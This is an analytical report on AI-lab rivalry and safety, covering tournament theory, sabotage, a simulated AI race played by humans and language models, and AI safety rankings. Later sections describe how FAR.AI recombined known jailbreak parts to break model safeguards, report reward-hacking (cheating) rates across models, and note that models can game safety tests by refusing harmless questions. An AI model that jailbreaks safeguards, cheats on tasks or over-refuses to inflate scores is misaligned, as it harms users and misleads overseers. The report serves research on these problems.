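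The belief that current models pose little risk explains light safeguards on those models better than it explains a small safety research budget. People who expect serious danger within a few years have a reason to fund research now, even if today's models are harmless. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning AI that far exceeds human ability and is not clearly on track to have one. Axios also quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as believing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

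Better data could separate the three causes, because each predicts that spending will change at different times:

- If rivalry is the main cause, safety's share of compute and testing time should fall when a rival draws level, and rise when a rule binds every lab.
- If cost is the main cause, safety's share should fall when customers want more compute than the lab has and recover when there is capacity to spare, whoever is in the lead.
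- If belief is the main cause, the share should rise after accidents and alarming test results, even when neither the race nor the price of compute has changed.

Testing these predictions would require figures from several labs over at least a year, and the dates of releases, changes of leader and accidents. Records of the compute that safety teams requested and executives refused, with the reasons, would help even more. Kahn describes such refusals in an account of the Superalignment team, but does not say whether OpenAI needed the chips for customers or for the race.

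Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to collect the compute figures. Each lab would log every job it runs on its chips, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from those it had labeled as not advancing capability, and an outside auditor would check the results. Anthropic similarly calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

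Safety work is hard to define precisely, as Dean and Larsen admit. They count any work that improves capability as capability work, even if it also makes models safer. A lab that counted such work as safety could report a much larger share without changing its work. Dean and Larsen estimate that strict auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if labs tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the possible error is as large as the share Anthropic reported for safety, so audits would catch a large shift of resources but could miss a cut to a small safety budget.

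Competition also limits what labs reveal. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusual access to study how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Records of how a lab divides its compute could also reveal its research plans, so a lab in a close race has a reason to withhold the figures that would show how the race affects it.

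## Risk-taking and sabotage by contestants

Public records from AI labs aren't enough to determine how much rivalry affects how careful the labs are about safety, but there is far more data on how people compete in sport, finance and laboratory experiments. Besides working harder, contestants in those settings can gain rank by taking a gamble that might lift them past a rival or by making the rival do worse.

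### Why a contestant who is behind gambles

Suppose the leader is certain to score 55 and its only rival is certain to score 50. The rival will lose unless it changes its method. If it switches to one that is equally likely to score 40 or 60, its average stays at 50, but it now wins half the time. Losing by 15 is no worse for the rival than losing by 5, so it would even accept a method that is equally likely to score 20 or 60, which lowers its average to 40. The leader would rather avoid such gambles, because an equal chance of scoring 45 or 65 would turn its certain win into an even chance.

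Working faster can be a gamble of this kind. In *Competition and Risk-Taking*, Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022) model a contestant's result as its starting position plus its pace, minus its mistakes. Mistakes are random, and each extra unit of pace adds one unit to their average size. Haste therefore improves the best possible result and leaves the average unchanged. In a simple case with two contestants, the average mistake equals the pace. If the leader starts G points ahead and works at pace L, a follower working at pace F wins with probability

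L/(L + F) × e^(−(G + L − F)/L),

as long as F is no more than G + L. With a head start of 10 and a leader's pace of 10, the follower wins 18% of the time at a pace of 10, 24% at 15 and 33% at 20. The leader gains by being careful. Against a follower working at a pace of 10, slowing down from 10 to 5 raises the leader's chance from 82% to 88%, and speeding up to 20 lowers it to 75%.

A follower who is far behind gains little from hurrying a bit more. Going from a pace of 10 to 15 raises its chance of winning by about 6 percentage points when the gap is 10, but by less than 1 when the gap is 30. The full model also penalizes working at an unnatural pace, so distant followers hurry less. This is a milder form of the discouragement that can make a trailing lab give up. Gürtler and colleagues find that contestants take the most risk when they are close together and when there are many of them.

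An AI lab that shortens its testing makes a similar trade, releasing sooner but making its model more likely to fail badly. An athlete suffers most of the harm from their own mistake, but much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on other people, so the risk is more tempting for a lab than it is in the contest model. Hvide's prize for moderate results and Gilpatric's penalty for last place are both attempts to remove this temptation.

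### Fund managers

The best-known test of the theory concerns mutual funds, which pool investors' money and compete for more of it. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) explains that new investment tends to go to the funds with the highest returns in a calendar year. A manager who is behind in June would lose little by falling further behind but gain a lot by catching up before December.

In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) studied 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. They measured how much each fund's returns fluctuated before and after mid-year. Funds that were behind at that point tended to increase their volatility more than funds that were ahead. The difference grew over the period, as the industry expanded and investors paid more attention to performance. That trend fits the theory, because investors' attention makes the prize large.

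Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, challenged the result by measuring volatility from daily returns. Half a year contains only six monthly returns but more than 120 daily ones, so daily estimates are much more precise. With daily data, the difference between trailing and leading funds disappeared. Busse attributed the discrepancy to correlation between one day's return and the next. If a rise tends to follow a rise, gains and losses accumulate over a month, so monthly returns make a fund look more volatile than daily returns do.

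The fund evidence is therefore weak. It is also hard to interpret, even with daily data, because a fund's volatility depends on the market as well as on the manager's choices. A better test would observe the risk a contestant meant to take.

### Weightlifters, drivers and biathletes

Weightlifters announce how much they will attempt before each lift. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses these announcements, with 41,550 observations of individual attempts by 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Each athlete gets three attempts at each of two lifts, and only the best successful attempt at each lift counts. A heavier weight is worth more if lifted, but the athlete is more likely to fail and gain nothing.

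Athletes fail often enough that the ranking changes constantly. They succeed in 73% of first attempts at the first type of lift but only 40% of third attempts. Within one competition, an athlete's highest and lowest interim ranks differ by 6.4 places on average. Genakos and Pagliero could therefore compare the same athlete at different ranks on the same day, which rules out the explanation that bolder athletes tend to rank lower.

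Athletes took more risk when they were somewhat behind. The weight they announced rose from first place to sixth, then fell, and by about seventeenth place was no different from the leader's. In the estimates that best account for the effect of earlier lifts on rank, an athlete in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kilograms more than the same athlete would in first. This is half the usual increase between attempts. Simpler estimates put the difference at 0.7 to 0.9 kilograms.

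The prizes seem to explain the pattern. Between neighboring ranks, risk rose most from first to second place (0.4 kilograms) and from third to fourth (0.2 kilograms). The leader has no higher place to gain by taking risks. Only the top three win medals, so an athlete in fourth has much more to gain from moving up one place than to lose from moving down one.

Leaders were also worse at lifting the weights they had announced. The same athlete was at least 10% more likely to lift a given weight when ranked sixth than when ranked first. Genakos and Pagliero attribute this to pressure rather than low effort, since leaders have strong reasons to try hard. So leaders' caution does not guarantee that they fail less often.

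Stock-car racing suggests that contestants who are ahead also take risks if enough rivals are close behind. In *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) examined crashes in NASCAR's top series from 1990 to 2003. For each driver, they counted the rivals close enough behind in the standings to overtake and the rivals close enough ahead to be overtaken. Drivers crashed more often when they had more rivals close behind. The number of rivals close behind had a larger effect than the number close ahead, and its effect was largest when the standings had become fairly stable.

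This need not contradict the weightlifting study. A leader with one rival slightly behind is the favorite and benefits from caution, but a leader with ten such rivals may have the best chance of any contestant and still probably lose, so it has a reason to gamble too. Crashes are also a rougher measure of risk-taking than announced weights, since a driver surrounded by evenly matched rivals may also crash more often because the cars are close together.

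Biathlon more closely resembles the choice between speed and care. Athletes ski several laps and stop to shoot at targets, and those who ski faster just before shooting miss more often. Gürtler and colleagues found that athletes skied faster before the last round of shooting when more competitors were near them, or when the gaps to the next competitors were shorter. The athletes' general taste for risk, as measured in a survey, did not explain the result.

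If labs behave like these athletes, a group of closely matched labs poses more danger than a single lab far behind. Several labs' models have often been within a few points of one another on Epoch AI's index, so a lab in that group can have rivals close ahead and close behind. But athletes face the same contest many times a year and know the odds of a failed lift quite well, while no lab has comparable experience with the worst failures of its models.

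People also take risks that the prizes don't justify. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) designed laboratory tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10% of participants followed it in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Participants took less risk when they had fewer rivals and when they no longer saw what the winner of each round had chosen. The winner's choice is misleading in such a game because the winner often gambled and got lucky. Labs can be misled in the same way if they copy a rival that skipped a precaution and came to no harm.

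### People in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment on the choice between speed and safety. Two people each played a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. A safe choice earned 1 unit of the experiment's currency if the rival also chose safe and 0.6 if the rival chose unsafe. An unsafe choice earned 2.4 and 2 units in the same two cases.

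The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared them. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The risk of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser did not face this risk and kept the earnings from each round.

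The following table gives one player's expected earnings in a nine-round race, calculated from these rules.

| Maximum risk | Both always choose safe | Both always choose unsafe | One unsafe step against a rival who always chooses safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At a maximum of 60% or 90%, the two players do far better if both stay safe, but a single unsafe step is enough to take the whole prize from a rival who stays safe. At 10%, there is hardly a dilemma, because both players do slightly better by racing recklessly.

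Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The two main preregistered predictions were that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people who liked risk would choose unsafe more often. The results supported neither prediction. Unsafe play differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations between the two risk levels, and participants' taste for risk did not predict how often they chose unsafe.

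The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people did not behave as their model had predicted. Participants in that group chose the unsafe option more often than those in the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation. A figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the regression estimates and effect sizes both support the one reported here. People therefore responded to a large difference in risk, but not to the difference the study was designed to test.

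The results in the paper's title come from a later, exploratory analysis, in which Fernández Domingos and Han looked for anything in a race that predicted an unsafe choice in the next round. The table shows their estimates in log-odds, where a positive number means an unsafe choice was more likely.

| Predictor | Simple model | Model with interactions | Regression planned in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
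| Rival's last choice was unsafe | 0.832 (p < 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Each step ahead of the rival | 0.065 (not significant) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
| Own first choice was unsafe | 0.207 (p < 0.1) | 0.217 (p < 0.1) | Not included |

In the last two columns, the first two rows describe play after both players chose safe or, in the first row, after only the rival chose unsafe. An estimate of 0.607 means that a player who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time does so 65% of the time after the rival chooses unsafe.

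The response to a rival's unsafe move is the more reliable of the two main findings, and has the same sign in every version. But it shrinks by about half in the planned regression, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play. Part of the apparent response may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were reckless from the start.

The evidence does not establish that falling behind drives unsafe development, because the effect barely reaches significance in one version of the model and changes sign in another. In the model with interactions, being one step behind raises a player's chance of choosing unsafe from 50% to 57%, but only after a round in which both players chose safe. After a round in which the player chose unsafe and the rival chose safe, the estimates add up to +0.17 for each step ahead, so players in front were slightly more likely to choose unsafe. Players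 in front were also somewhat more likely to choose unsafe in the simplest model that leaves out first choices (0.106, p < 0.1).

The rules may also explain why trailing players choose unsafe. Only winners and tied players can suffer a setback, so a player who is sure to lose earns more in every round by choosing unsafe and risks nothing. Such a player might choose unsafe even with no hope of catching up. Trailing AI labs do face a risk, because a dangerous model can ruin a lab even if it isn't in the lead.

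Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge several other limits. The risks players took could harm only themselves, not their rivals or the public. Players' choices and positions also depended on earlier events in the race, so the estimates don't isolate cause and effect. Most importantly, every participant had a rival and the same prize. Without a comparison group that developed the technology alone or for a smaller prize, the experiment can show how people behaved while competing, but not whether competition made them less safe.

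The participants' tendency to answer one unsafe move with another resembles OpenAI's policy clause on less careful rivals, except that the participants did not have to meet any conditions like those in the clause.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the game in two-player races and compared them with 340 of the human participants. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on this study.

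| Player | Share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average, but none of the models matched the variety of human behavior. A computer program found eleven common patterns of play, all of which occurred among the humans. About 13% of the players' records, including half of GPT-5.4-nano's, fit none of the patterns. Almost all of Claude Opus 5's and Claude Sonnet 5's races followed one of two patterns, both of which began with mutual safety.

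A rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for humans and for Claude Sonnet 5. It had almost no predictive value for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on the gap between the players.

Pham and colleagues tested the effect of rank in races with three to five players. Without instructions about its personality, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe in 20% of rounds when leading and 33% when last. When the researchers told it to act like someone fairly tolerant of risk, it chose unsafe in 63% of rounds when leading and 50% when last. Leading may not have caused the higher rate, because unsafe moves are faster and a model that makes many of them is more likely to be in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano, without personality instructions, chose unsafe about 85% of the time whatever its rank.

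Instructions to adopt a personality mattered far more than rank. Switching from the most cautious personality to the most daring raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' willingness to take risks, measured before the game, had almost no relation to how they played.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a comprehension test to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may do better, but sensible-looking choices don't prove that they followed the race. The study is therefore poor evidence about how people who run labs behave. It is better evidence about AI agents that might one day make such choices for a company, since their caution could depend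 on a sentence in their instructions.

### When a bigger prize rewards harm

A contestant can also gain rank by making a rival's result worse. Economists call this sabotage. Edward Lazear extended the tournament model to include it in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989). In a tournament, lowering a rival's output by one unit improves a worker's chance of winning exactly as much as raising one's own output by one unit. Each worker therefore increases both effort and sabotage until

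marginal cost of effort = marginal cost of sabotage = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0),

where W₁ − W₂ is again the prize spread and g(0) measures how often luck leaves the workers nearly level. A larger spread raises both.

In the earlier example of two workers, a spread of 500 led each to supply about 14 units of effort. If a unit of sabotage costs a worker twice as much at the margin as a unit of effort, each also adds about 7 units of sabotage, which cuts the other's output from about 14 to 7. Neither gains, because both still win half the time.

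Lazear concluded that employers should pay more equally when workers can harm one another. In this example, sabotage lowers the best spread from 500 to about 167. A wider spread still draws out more effort, but sabotage destroys half of what that effort produces, and both the effort and the sabotage are a burden on the workers. Sabotage is therefore another reason to shrink the prize for first place, besides the prize's effect on safety budgets.

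The same change to the two-lab example shows where the resources come from. Suppose a lab can spend z units on hindering its rival, and this spending divides the rival's performance in the contest by the fourth root of 1 + z.

| Prize for first place | Capability | Safety | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | 62 | 31 | 7 |
| 8 | 67 | 22 | 10 |
| 16 | 72 | 14 | 13 |

At a prize of 8, each lab spends less on safety than the 25 units it would spend if sabotage were impossible. Customers also lose, because sabotage cuts performance by 45%. Each lab's 67 units of capability spending achieve only as much as 37 would without sabotage. The labs would be less safe and have worse models than if they had decided together. The strength of sabotage in this example is arbitrary, but the direction of the effect follows from Lazear's result.

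Sabotage is most attractive when there are only two contestants. If there are five, harming one helps the other three as much as it helps the saboteur, who takes on all the effort and risk. Adding labs could therefore reduce sabotage even when it makes the race more dangerous overall.

### Sabotage in an office and on the football field

People rarely admit to sabotage, so for *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2010), Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm ran an experiment in which participants could sabotage one another. Participants prepared letters and addressed envelopes by hand. Some earned a fixed amount for each envelope, and others also competed for a bonus. In some sessions, participants counted and rated one another's work, and their judgments affected pay. An independent auditor also rated the quality, so the researchers could tell when participants marked someone down unfairly.

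Participants rated their peers more harshly when they were competing for the bonus. The bonus made people work harder only when their peers had no say in the result. When peers did have a say, people worked less because they expected to be sabotaged with unfairly low ratings. Competition also made the work sloppier.

In the 1990s, professional football leagues raised the stakes for teams that could already harm one another. They began to give three points for a win instead of two, hoping for more attacking play and more goals. A draw still earned one point, so the difference between winning and drawing doubled. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, in *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2005), compared Spanish league matches before and after the change. As a control, they used the same teams' matches in a cup competition where the incentives had not changed.

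The stronger reward for winning led teams to attack more, as the leagues had hoped, but also to commit more fouls to stop their opponents. Spectators supposedly wanted more goals, but the number did not rise. Teams that were ahead defended more, since they would now lose two points if the match ended in a draw. The rule also encouraged teams that were drawing late in a match to take risks. An even chance of winning or losing had been worth one point on average, the same as a draw, but was now worth 1.5.

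*Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* studied professional teams that began a two-stage tournament from unequal positions. In theory, the leading side will sabotage its rival to protect its lead, and the trailing side will take more risk in the second stage. The study found support for neither prediction. Referees, reputation and a shortage of opportunities can all limit sabotage, so the incentive in Lazear's model isn't enough to predict how much will occur.

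### What would count as sabotage among AI labs

Labs often harm rivals without sabotage by doing better work, as when one releases a better model and takes customers from the others. A stricter test for sabotage is whether a lab gives something up to lower a rival's performance and would have no reason to do so if they weren't competing. Few acts by AI labs clearly pass this test, because most have another possible motive.

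Cutting off a rival's access to a model is the strongest candidate for sabotage. WIRED reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. Anthropic turned away a paying customer, and OpenAI's engineers lost a coding tool shortly before the release of GPT-5. But Anthropic said that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products, and that it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. A company that wants to stop others from copying its product has a reason to restrict access even if it doesn't mind their success.

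Two months earlier, Anthropic had sharply cut Claude access for Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of compute. Only the first reason depends on the rivalry, since a compute shortage would apply to any customer. The case for calling a refusal sabotage would be much stronger if a lab had spare capacity and still refused to sell to a rival on the terms it offered everyone else. Refusing access for safety tests would be worse still, because it would remove an outside check on the lab's model.

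Lawsuits can drain a rival's money and its managers' time even when they fail. Elon Musk, who founded the competing lab xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024 and asked a federal court to block its conversion to a for-profit company. In March 2025, the judge refused to order an immediate halt. OpenAI countersued the next month and accused Musk of trying to slow it down. But Musk had also helped found OpenAI and given it money when it was a nonprofit, so he could have had reason to sue even without the rivalry. Under US antitrust law, a suit is a sham only if no reasonable litigant could expect to win it and its real purpose is to hurt a competitor through the legal process itself. Because a sincere suit can also slow a rival, the timing of a filing is weak evidence of sabotage.

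Withholding a safety finding is harder to classify. Suppose a lab discovers a way around its own model's safeguards that probably works on other models too, then fixes its own model and tells nobody. By the strict test, this is secrecy rather than sabotage, because the lab has chosen not to help its rivals but hasn't lowered their performance. Paying a researcher not to warn other labs would count as sabotage, but secrecy may be just as bad for the public.

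A lab has the least reason to withhold a finding when an accident anywhere would hurt everyone, as in Polborn's model, because silence would endanger the lab itself. It is most tempted when an accident would harm only the rival and its customers. A lab may also withhold a finding because it is useful for capability. Anthropic gave this reason for removing evidence from METR's report on its research speed, so the removal is not evidence that it hid a warning.

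Labs have also shared findings that could embarrass a competitor. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for dangerous behavior and published the results. Finding faults in a rival's model may lower the rival's standing, but it also gives the rival a chance to fix them. As in the envelope experiment, a lab that grades a competitor has a reason to grade harshly. Independent evaluators, or tests that others can repeat, would reduce this danger.

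Copying doesn't count as sabotage, because a lab that trains a model on a competitor's outputs improves its own model without making the competitor's worse. Copying may break a contract and make expensive research less profitable, but those are different harms with different remedies. Ordinary hiring doesn't count either, even if a lab offers enormous pay and leaves its rival short of staff, because the lab wants the person's work.

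Paying people not to work is a borderline case of sabotage. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used agreements to keep some staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year, while still paying them. The company may want to protect secrets, which lose value as the field advances, but the agreements also deprive rivals of skilled researchers during that time.

These cases are too few and ambiguous to show that labs sabotage one another often, or that they do it more as the prize grows. Public reports are also a skewed sample, because they include lawsuits and open refusals of access but miss quiet decisions not to pass on a warning. There is no well-documented public case of a frontier lab deliberately damaging a rival's models or data. Better evidence would come from comparing how a lab treats rivals with how it treats other customers of similar size, and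 checking whether the difference widens when the lab and its rival have models close in rank. For safety findings, it would help to know when a lab discovered a flaw that affects other models and when it told their developers.

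## Whether ranking companies on safety changes what they do

Penalizing the least safe lab, requiring a minimum level of safety, and counting safety in the score all depend on someone measuring safety and on labs responding by becoming safer rather than learning to look safer. Governments and rating agencies have graded companies in other industries for decades, and economists have studied how those companies responded.

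### Restaurants, surgeons and polluters

In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced cards that showed a restaurant's hygiene grade in its window. An A meant at least 90 points out of 100 at the last inspection, a B 80 to 89, and a C 70 to 79. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to respond to them. Where cities made the cards compulsory, a restaurant's revenue rose by about 5.7% with an A and 0.7% with a B, and fell by about 1% with a C. They also found that the cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, a result that made restaurant grades the standard example of successful disclosure.

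*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) disputed the 20% figure. Ho and colleagues collected more hospital records and added data on illnesses that doctors must report by law. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began, so admissions in Los Angeles would have fallen even without them. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same "effect". Their re-analysis concerned illness, so the findings on scores and revenue still stand. But higher scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens than a fall in illness would have been, especially if inspectors become reluctant to give 89 points when 90 earns an A.

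The gap between score and outcome was wider in heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's and surgeon's death rate after bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. New York's results appeared to improve greatly. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) reported that the adjusted death rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992.

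Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) reached a much less favorable conclusion in *Is More Information Better?* They compared the records of elderly heart-attack patients in the two states with those in the rest of the United States from 1987 to 1994. They could measure the report cards' overall effect by looking at all heart-attack patients, because surgeons' choices about whom to operate on don't affect who is in that group. After the cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were healthier before surgery than the trend elsewhere would predict, with earlier hospital costs roughly 4% to 5% lower. The cards also helped match difficult cases with suitable hospitals. On balance, though, care became more expensive and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest.

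Adjusting for illness didn't prevent this because surgeons know things about their patients that the formula leaves out. Suppose a surgeon has 80 patients with a 1% risk of death and 20 with a 10% risk, but the formula puts the second group's risk at 6%. The surgeon can expect 2.8 deaths where the formula predicts 2, and so looks 40% worse than average. By turning away the 20 sicker patients, the surgeon would look average without getting any better at surgery.

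Environmental ratings had a more encouraging result. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Chatterji and Toffel studied several hundred American companies after KLD, a rating agency that advised socially responsible investors, began to cover more firms. Companies that received a poor first rating later cut their toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. The comparison with unrated companies matters because a company with unusually high emissions might well have cut them anyway. Poorly rated companies responded most when they could cut emissions cheaply or had more to gain from a better rating, as in heavily regulated industries.

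In each industry, the people and companies being ranked improved their results in the easiest way available. For restaurants, this was often cleaning, and customers who saw a C could eat elsewhere. Many polluters cut the emissions that were cheapest to remove. For surgeons, choosing healthier patients was easier than saving more of the sick ones. A safety ranking of AI labs therefore needs an audience that can reward or punish the labs, and a measure that labs can improve more easily by being safe than by any other means.

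### Four rankings of AI companies

The oldest of the AI rankings measures disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they reveal about topics such as training data, the model and its use. The companies it covers vary between editions.

| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
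| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 |

The rise in 2024 is the best evidence that any AI ranking has changed what companies do. The indicators were the same as in 2023, but the researchers asked each company for a report instead of searching for public information themselves. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for most of the 21-point gain. However, answering a questionnaire takes little effort, and the companies' greater openness doesn't show that they became more careful.

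Scores fell 17 points in 2025 after that gain, partly because Stanford CRFM made the test harder by changing the indicators and demanding more useful answers on several of them. Companies also lost interest, and the share of those contacted that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, with Meta down 29 points and Mistral down 37. Mistral and Anthropic stopped preparing reports, so the researchers had to gather the information themselves. Even so, Anthropic lost fewer than 10 points. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and the image company Midjourney shared last place with 14.

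The AI Safety Index comes closer to ranking safety itself. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The institute hopes that comparable grades will create reputational pressure to offset the pressure to put profit first. The table shows the overall grades since the index began.

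| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | F | D | D− |
| Alibaba | – | – | D− | D− |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

The four leading companies have better grades than in 2024, but nearly all of that improvement came by the end of 2025. In the latest edition, one company rose, four fell and three stayed where they were. Small changes in these grades mean little because the indicators and some of the experts have changed. OpenAI, for example, scored 2.28, which was 0.02 short of another C+. The four leaders are also the companies that weakened their pledges to pause, which is more telling than small changes in their grades. In *AI companies retreat from safety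 pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had replaced it. No company scored above D+ on what the index calls existential safety, which concerns keeping control of very capable AI.

If AI labs behaved like the companies KLD rated, those with the worst grades would have improved the most. Meta fits this pattern, rising from an F to fourth place. But xAI, now SpaceXAI, fell from fourth to seventh place in half a year.

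The other two rankings test models directly and don't need a lab's cooperation. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026 to measure how well a model's safeguards withstand people seeking help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the researchers split known jailbreaks (ways of getting past safeguards) into parts, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area, then estimated what finding such an attack would cost.

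Finding an attack that worked in every area cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that one would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker with little skill. With an expert attacker, the number of universal jailbreaks for some models rose tenfold.

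FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any frontier model should withstand. It includes only attacks that other developers already defend against, so a lab can't object that meeting the standard is technically impossible. The standard rises when the best labs improve their defenses and FAR.AI updates the list. It wouldn't rise if those labs all stopped improving, and no lab has to meet it unless a customer or a government requires it.

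It is too early to say whether Google or xAI strengthened their safeguards in response, but an earlier FAR.AI test offers a hint. In August 2025, FAR.AI measured how often models tried to persuade people of conspiracy theories and harmful ideas, and it later repeated the test on newer models. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that GPT and Claude improved while Gemini got worse. Publicity didn't lead every lab to improve, and the two that did might have improved without it.

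Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the newest of the four, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on December 1, 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One measures reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score without doing the task. The table combines the tracker's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

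| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The tracker can't have influenced these models, because they all came out before it did. Google's Gemini 4 models cheat far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the tracker had come out between them, people might have credited it with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

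### When labs train for the test

A lab can improve its safety ranking by preparing for the specific questions on the test, as labs have done with capability rankings. When the test measures safeguards, some of this preparation is useful. FAR.AI found the components of several successful jailbreaks on public forums, where anyone could locate them in about fifteen minutes, so a lab that blocks those attacks also stops real attackers who copy them. Preparation becomes a problem when the lab blocks only the exact wording used in the test and leaves close variants open.

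Ranking bodies mostly try to prevent gaming by keeping parts of their tests secret. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, and it has collected new attacks through 19 public contests with cash prizes since September 2024. FAR.AI withholds some of its attacks. Secrecy also makes a test harder to check, since a lab that disputes its rank can't examine the questions. Changing a test makes it harder to compare results over time. The new indicators in the 2025 transparency index made old answers less useful, but they also made it impossible to say exactly how much less open companies had become.

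None of these measures stops a company from improving its score by making its model refuse too many questions, the way surgeons in New York turned away the sickest patients to improve theirs. A model that refuses every question about chemistry will get a perfect score on a test that counts only answers that could help someone make a chemical weapon, but it also won't help students and chemists. A ranking can discourage this by also counting how often a model refuses harmless questions on the same subjects.

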